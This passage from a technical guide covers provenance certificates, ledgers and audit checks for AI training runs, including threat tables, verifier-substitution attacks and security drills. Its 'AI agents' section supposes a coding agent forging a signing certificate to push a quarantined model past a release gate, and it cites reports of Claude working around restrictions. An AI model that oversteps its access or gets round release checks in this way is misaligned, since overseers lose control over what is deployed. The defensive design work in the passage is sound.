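The right-hand column holds only if no one holds more than one position. In a small company, one person may run the platform, keep the key and operate the ledger. That person could then rewrite anything that outsiders have not copied.

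#### AI agents

An AI agent can do damage without anyone intending it. Suppose the supplier lets a coding agent use an engineer's login to start training runs and repair failed jobs. The gate quarantines a model because its certificate lacks the dataset digest, and the agent's task is to get the model into service. If the login also gives access to the signing service, the agent could request a new certificate with a digest of whatever files it finds. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions, though those found so far had minimal real-world impact.

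If the agent shared the engineer's login, the record would also attribute the agent's actions to the engineer. NIST's *Back to the Future* recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The credentials should last no longer than the agent does. NIST's future guidance may cover pipelines in which agents help with coding, testing and releases, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

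R-17's agent should be able to start runs from reviewed commits and read their records. It should not be able to sign, approve releases, delete records or change the gate's rules. The supplier should require human approval only for releases, key changes and deletions, because NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without thinking.

### Threats and the checks that reveal them

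The table assumes that the supplier is honest as a company, though individual employees may not be.

| Threat | Likely attacker | What changes | Which check reveals it | What the check assumes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False recording | Platform administrator | The record describes training that did not happen | Re-execution of random steps | The platform sealed the run before the draw; the auditor has matching hardware | A single bad step will probably escape |
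| Unrecorded input | Developer; outsider using a shared cache | The run reads data or code that the certificate omits | Comparison with the storage and cache logs | A separate system keeps those logs | Inputs that arrive by another route |
| Omission of a whole run | Developer; platform administrator | No certificate exists | Comparison of certificates with run numbers and computing bills | The bills come from someone else | Runs on machines unknown to the auditor |
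| Alteration | Platform administrator; ledger operator | A certificate field or ledger entry | Signature, hash chain and saved tree head | An outsider saved the head before the change | Changes since the last saved head |
| Deletion | Platform administrator; ledger operator | Entries or files disappear | Consistency proof for entries; recorded digests for files | An outsider has a head or certificate that covers them | The auditor may never recover the contents |
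| Split view | Ledger operator | Different readers see different histories | Witness signatures, or readers comparing heads | Enough witnesses are honest | Readers who check neither |
| Key theft | Outsider; dishonest key holder | New, validly signed certificates appear | Count of signatures against runs; date of entry in an outside log | The thief cannot falsify both counts; investigators can date the theft | Forgeries accepted before anyone discovers the theft |
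| Replay | Outsider; developer | Only the use of a genuine document | Model digest, nonce, approval number and expiry time | The gate's clock and memory are correct | A withdrawn model, until its permission expires |
| Substitution of the verifier | Administrator of the verifier's machine | The checking program or its list of keys | A second verifier with separately obtained keys | The attacker controls only one of them | An attacker who controls both |

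In the best-documented real cases, attackers obtained genuine signatures without breaking a hash function or a signature algorithm. TanStack's attacker stole a signing identity from a running job, the DigiNotar intruders had a real authority issue their certificates, and a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture. A supplier with limited time should therefore first secure the signing service and whatever feeds it. Replacing weak algorithms is also urgent, but would not have prevented any of these three cases.

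### Runs without a certificate

Suppose the supplier's engineers train the chatbot in three runs, R-15, R-16 and R-17. The first two fail the safety test, and the engineers publish only R-17's certificate. Everything in it may be true, but the auditor can't tell that R-17 was the best of three attempts. Its test result therefore looks more reassuring than it should. Engineers could also hide a run because it used data they had no right to use.

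If someone tries to release a model from an unrecorded run, the gate will refuse it because its digest has no certificate. If the model stays inside the company, nobody may think to look for a certificate. *AIBoMGen* creates one for every job but acknowledges that a flaw in the platform could let a job bypass this step. Beshane explicitly excludes attackers who avoid the recording program altogether.

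To make omissions visible, R-17's platform should number each run and record its start in the ledger before training begins. Every number must then have a certificate or a signed record of failure. If R-15 and R-16 have neither, the auditor knows to ask about those runs. Anyone who keeps a signed receipt from Beshane's prototype can also challenge the operator later to produce the matching record. The platform could issue a similar receipt to the engineer who starts a run.

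Numbering doesn't help if the run never touched the platform. To detect such a run, the auditor needs outside evidence, such as the cloud provider's bills. Suppose the certificates for November's 30 runs add up to 310 hours of processor use, but the provider charged for 330. The missing 20 hours would be enough for another run as long as R-17. They could also have gone to debugging or crashed jobs, so the supplier would have to account for them.

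Omissions can also be accidental. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for such incidents missed a set of transcripts, which it found only while gathering material for METR.

### Substitution of the verifier

An attacker who controls the verifier doesn't need to forge a convincing certificate. The crudest method is to install a program that accepts every certificate. Adding one key to the trusted list is harder to notice, because the verifier behaves normally until the attacker uses the new key. The attacker could also reinstall an old version with a known fault, such as the first release of the model-signing tool, which could report success after a failed check.

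Submitting a certificate with a deliberate fault will expose a checking program that accepts everything. The fault should change from test to test, since an attacker could write a program that rejects one familiar test certificate and accepts all others. For important releases, a second team should run different checking software on another machine, with keys it obtained itself. The teams should also compare their lists of trusted keys, which would reveal an added key before anyone used it.

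*AIBoMGen* suggests including digests of the platform's own code in each bill of materials. This would reveal a careless update, but an attacker who replaced the code could make the new version write the old digests. Verification therefore has to start from something the attacker could not have altered. For R-17, this might be a printed digest of TP-3's public key that the supplier's security officer hands to the auditor in person.

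### What fails when an assumption is wrong

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, are unusually clear about what their checks assume. They designed a system for establishing who was responsible when a group of AI agents and robots causes an accident. Each agent signs its commands, and the system divides the record into periods and seals each one by publishing a signed Merkle root. The system does not cover training, but its four assumptions about attacks on the record apply to R-17 as well:

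| Assumption | What fails for R-17 without it | What still helps |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can forge a signature | Anyone could issue certificates in TP-3's name, with any date | Copies and digests that outsiders saved earlier |
| Nobody can find two files with the same digest | The supplier could train on one billing file and show the auditor another | A second digest from a different hash function |
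| Attacks on the record come only after its period is sealed | Someone could remove or change recent entries without a trace | Shorter periods; a second recorder |
| Signing keys stay with their owners | A thief's certificates would count as the platform's | Independent evidence of when each certificate existed |

Du and Chen call their second assumption collision resistance, but they describe the weaker property that nobody can find another file matching a digest already in the record. That property is enough to stop an attacker who arrives after the record is sealed, but not R-17's supplier, which could prepare two files with the same digest in advance.

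The threat model assumes that no key is stolen, but a key's holder can still misuse it. If an insider signs a harmful command with their own key, the record correctly names that person, as Du and Chen intend. R-17 doesn't identify an individual, because TP-3 belongs to a service. The signing service should therefore log which person, program or agent requested each signature.

Du and Chen also assume that agents influence each other only through recorded messages. In a simulation, they moved 31% of the coordination outside the record. The system then missed some responsibility (0.157 on its own scale) but did not overstate any agent's responsibility in 1,200 trials. An altered library in a shared cache would violate the same assumption for R-17. An auditor who finds nothing wrong should therefore limit the conclusion to the recorded inputs.

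When a message is deleted, the system can still report whose message is missing, because the sealed period contains the message's digest and its author's identity. It then gives a wider range for each participant's possible responsibility instead of clearing the culprit. It flagged all 450 simulated deletions, and the range always included the correct value. These tests involved no real robots, but the principle is sound for training audits too. If R-17's step-600 checkpoint disappears, the auditor should report that part of the run as unverified and never give the supplier a better result than the checkpoint would have.

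### The order of the checks

SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* puts the signature and the artifact's digest first, and only then compares the certificate with what the customer expects. For R-17, a full check could go like this:

1. Confirm that the checking program and its list of trusted keys are the expected versions.
2. Check the signature on each document over its exact bytes, using a key from that list, and confirm that nobody has revoked the key.
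3. Find the certificate in the ledger, and confirm that the ledger extends the last saved head and has enough witness signatures.
4. Check that the test result, approval and latest-version statement refer to the same model as the certificate, and that they are current and meant for this use.
5. Hash the model files, compare them with the certificate, and refuse any file that it does not list.
6. Check that the certificate has all the required fields and that the run finished properly.
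7. Examine the evidence that the record is true, such as a signed re-execution report.
8. Apply the rules on what is acceptable, store the decision and mark the approval as used. Only then load the model.

The gate hashes the model fairly late because hashing is slow. In Beshane's tests, checking a signature took about 26 microseconds and checking an inclusion proof about 4, while hashing a 100-gigabyte model can take minutes. If the gate hashed first, an outsider could keep it busy by sending large files with invalid certificates.

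The gate has to check an approval's signature before changing anything in its memory. If it marked approval numbers as used before checking signatures, an outsider could send forged approvals with likely numbers, and the gate would later refuse genuine approvals with the same numbers.

SLSA also points out that a check inside a package registry does not protect customers if someone compromises the registry, so R-17's customers have another reason to run the checks on their own machines.

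A gate can stop at the first failed check, but an auditor investigating an incident should run every check, because the combination of failures helps locate the attacker. If the signature is valid but the model's digest differs, someone probably changed the file after the platform signed the certificate. If everything matches but the certificate is missing from the ledger, someone may have access to TP-3.

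### Drills

A design can be sound on paper and still fail because someone left a setting at its default. Regular drills help to find such faults:

| Drill | What should happen | A fault to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Change one byte in a weight file | The gate refuses the model | The server loads a different copy from the one the gate checked |
| Restore the ledger from 13:50 and show it to the auditor | It conflicts with the head saved at 19:40 | A newly installed verifier has no saved head |
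| Use R-17's approval for a second release | The gate refuses it | After a restore from backup, the gate has lost its list of used approvals |
| Revoke a test key | Every gate stops accepting new certificates signed with it | A gate never downloads the revocation list |
| Add an unknown key to one verifier's list | The comparison with the second verifier's list reveals it | Both verifiers copy their lists from the same server |
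| Run a short job without a certificate | The comparison with the computing bills reveals it | The job is too short to stand out |

Beshane's test suite is the closest published equivalent. It includes altered statements, gaps in the numbering, signatures by an attacker's key, and requests that reuse an old number with new content. It does not test restoring an old ledger or revoking a key, because the prototype handles neither. R-17's supplier would have to develop those two drills itself.

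Each drill should begin with a genuine certificate that passes, because otherwise a gate that refuses everything would appear to work. The supplier should use a test model and a test key that is on the same lists as TP-3, because revoking TP-3 would cast doubt on real certificates. Someone outside the platform team should run the drills without warning the people who respond to alerts.

The time to detection matters as much as the result. Suppose the online gates reject the revoked test key within ten minutes, but a customer's isolated network takes five weeks to do so. A thief could then use a stolen key against that customer for five weeks after its revocation, and the threat model should include this delay. The supplier should repeat the drills whenever it changes the checking software or restores a gate from a backup.

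### When the supplier is the suspect

If the auditor suspects the supplier itself, the threat model must treat the platform administrator, key holder and ledger operator as working for the attacker, along with the machine owner if the supplier runs its own servers. Comparing the signing service's count with the scheduler's proves little, because the supplier controls both. A second approval from the same company adds no assurance. TP-3's signature still prevents the supplier from later denying what it claimed, but it is not independent evidence that the claim is true.

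SLSA notes that even Build Level 3, a high security rating, does not cover a malicious insider at the platform, so an auditor who suspects the supplier can't rely on the supplier's own platform, whatever its level.

Xia and colleagues assume that the company doing the training controls the whole computation and may lie about any of it. An audit of R-17 on this basis would use evidence that the supplier cannot produce alone:

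- Tree heads that the auditor saved during the run
- Digests that outside data providers signed before the run
- Bills from the cloud provider
- Test questions that the auditor chose after the supplier had committed to a model
- Re-execution on the auditor's own machines

Hardware reports belong on this list only if a neutral company hosts the servers.

A dishonest supplier might also collude with the auditor, a possibility that Xia and colleagues exclude. Their full design still makes collusion riskier, because a second auditor with the seal and the public random value can work out which steps the first should have checked. If the supplier has to keep the checkpoints and batches, the second auditor can repeat those checks and expose a false report.

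Sharing control of the ledger would also help. Du and Chen describe having the operator, the vendors and an insurer all sign each period of the record, so that none of them can rewrite it alone. For R-17, the signers could be the supplier, the auditor and a large customer. If readers required all three signatures, the supplier and the auditor could not create a second history without the customer. But the customer might sign a false record in good faith, because a signer who sees only digests cannot tell whether the training took place.

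An honest supplier may also need protection from the auditor. Xia and colleagues count a missing file as a failure, so a dishonest auditor could fail the supplier by claiming that a checkpoint never arrived. In Du and Chen's system, recipients sign a receipt for every message. R-17's auditor should likewise sign a receipt for every file. If the auditor refuses to sign, the supplier can deliver the files through a third party that keeps its own record.
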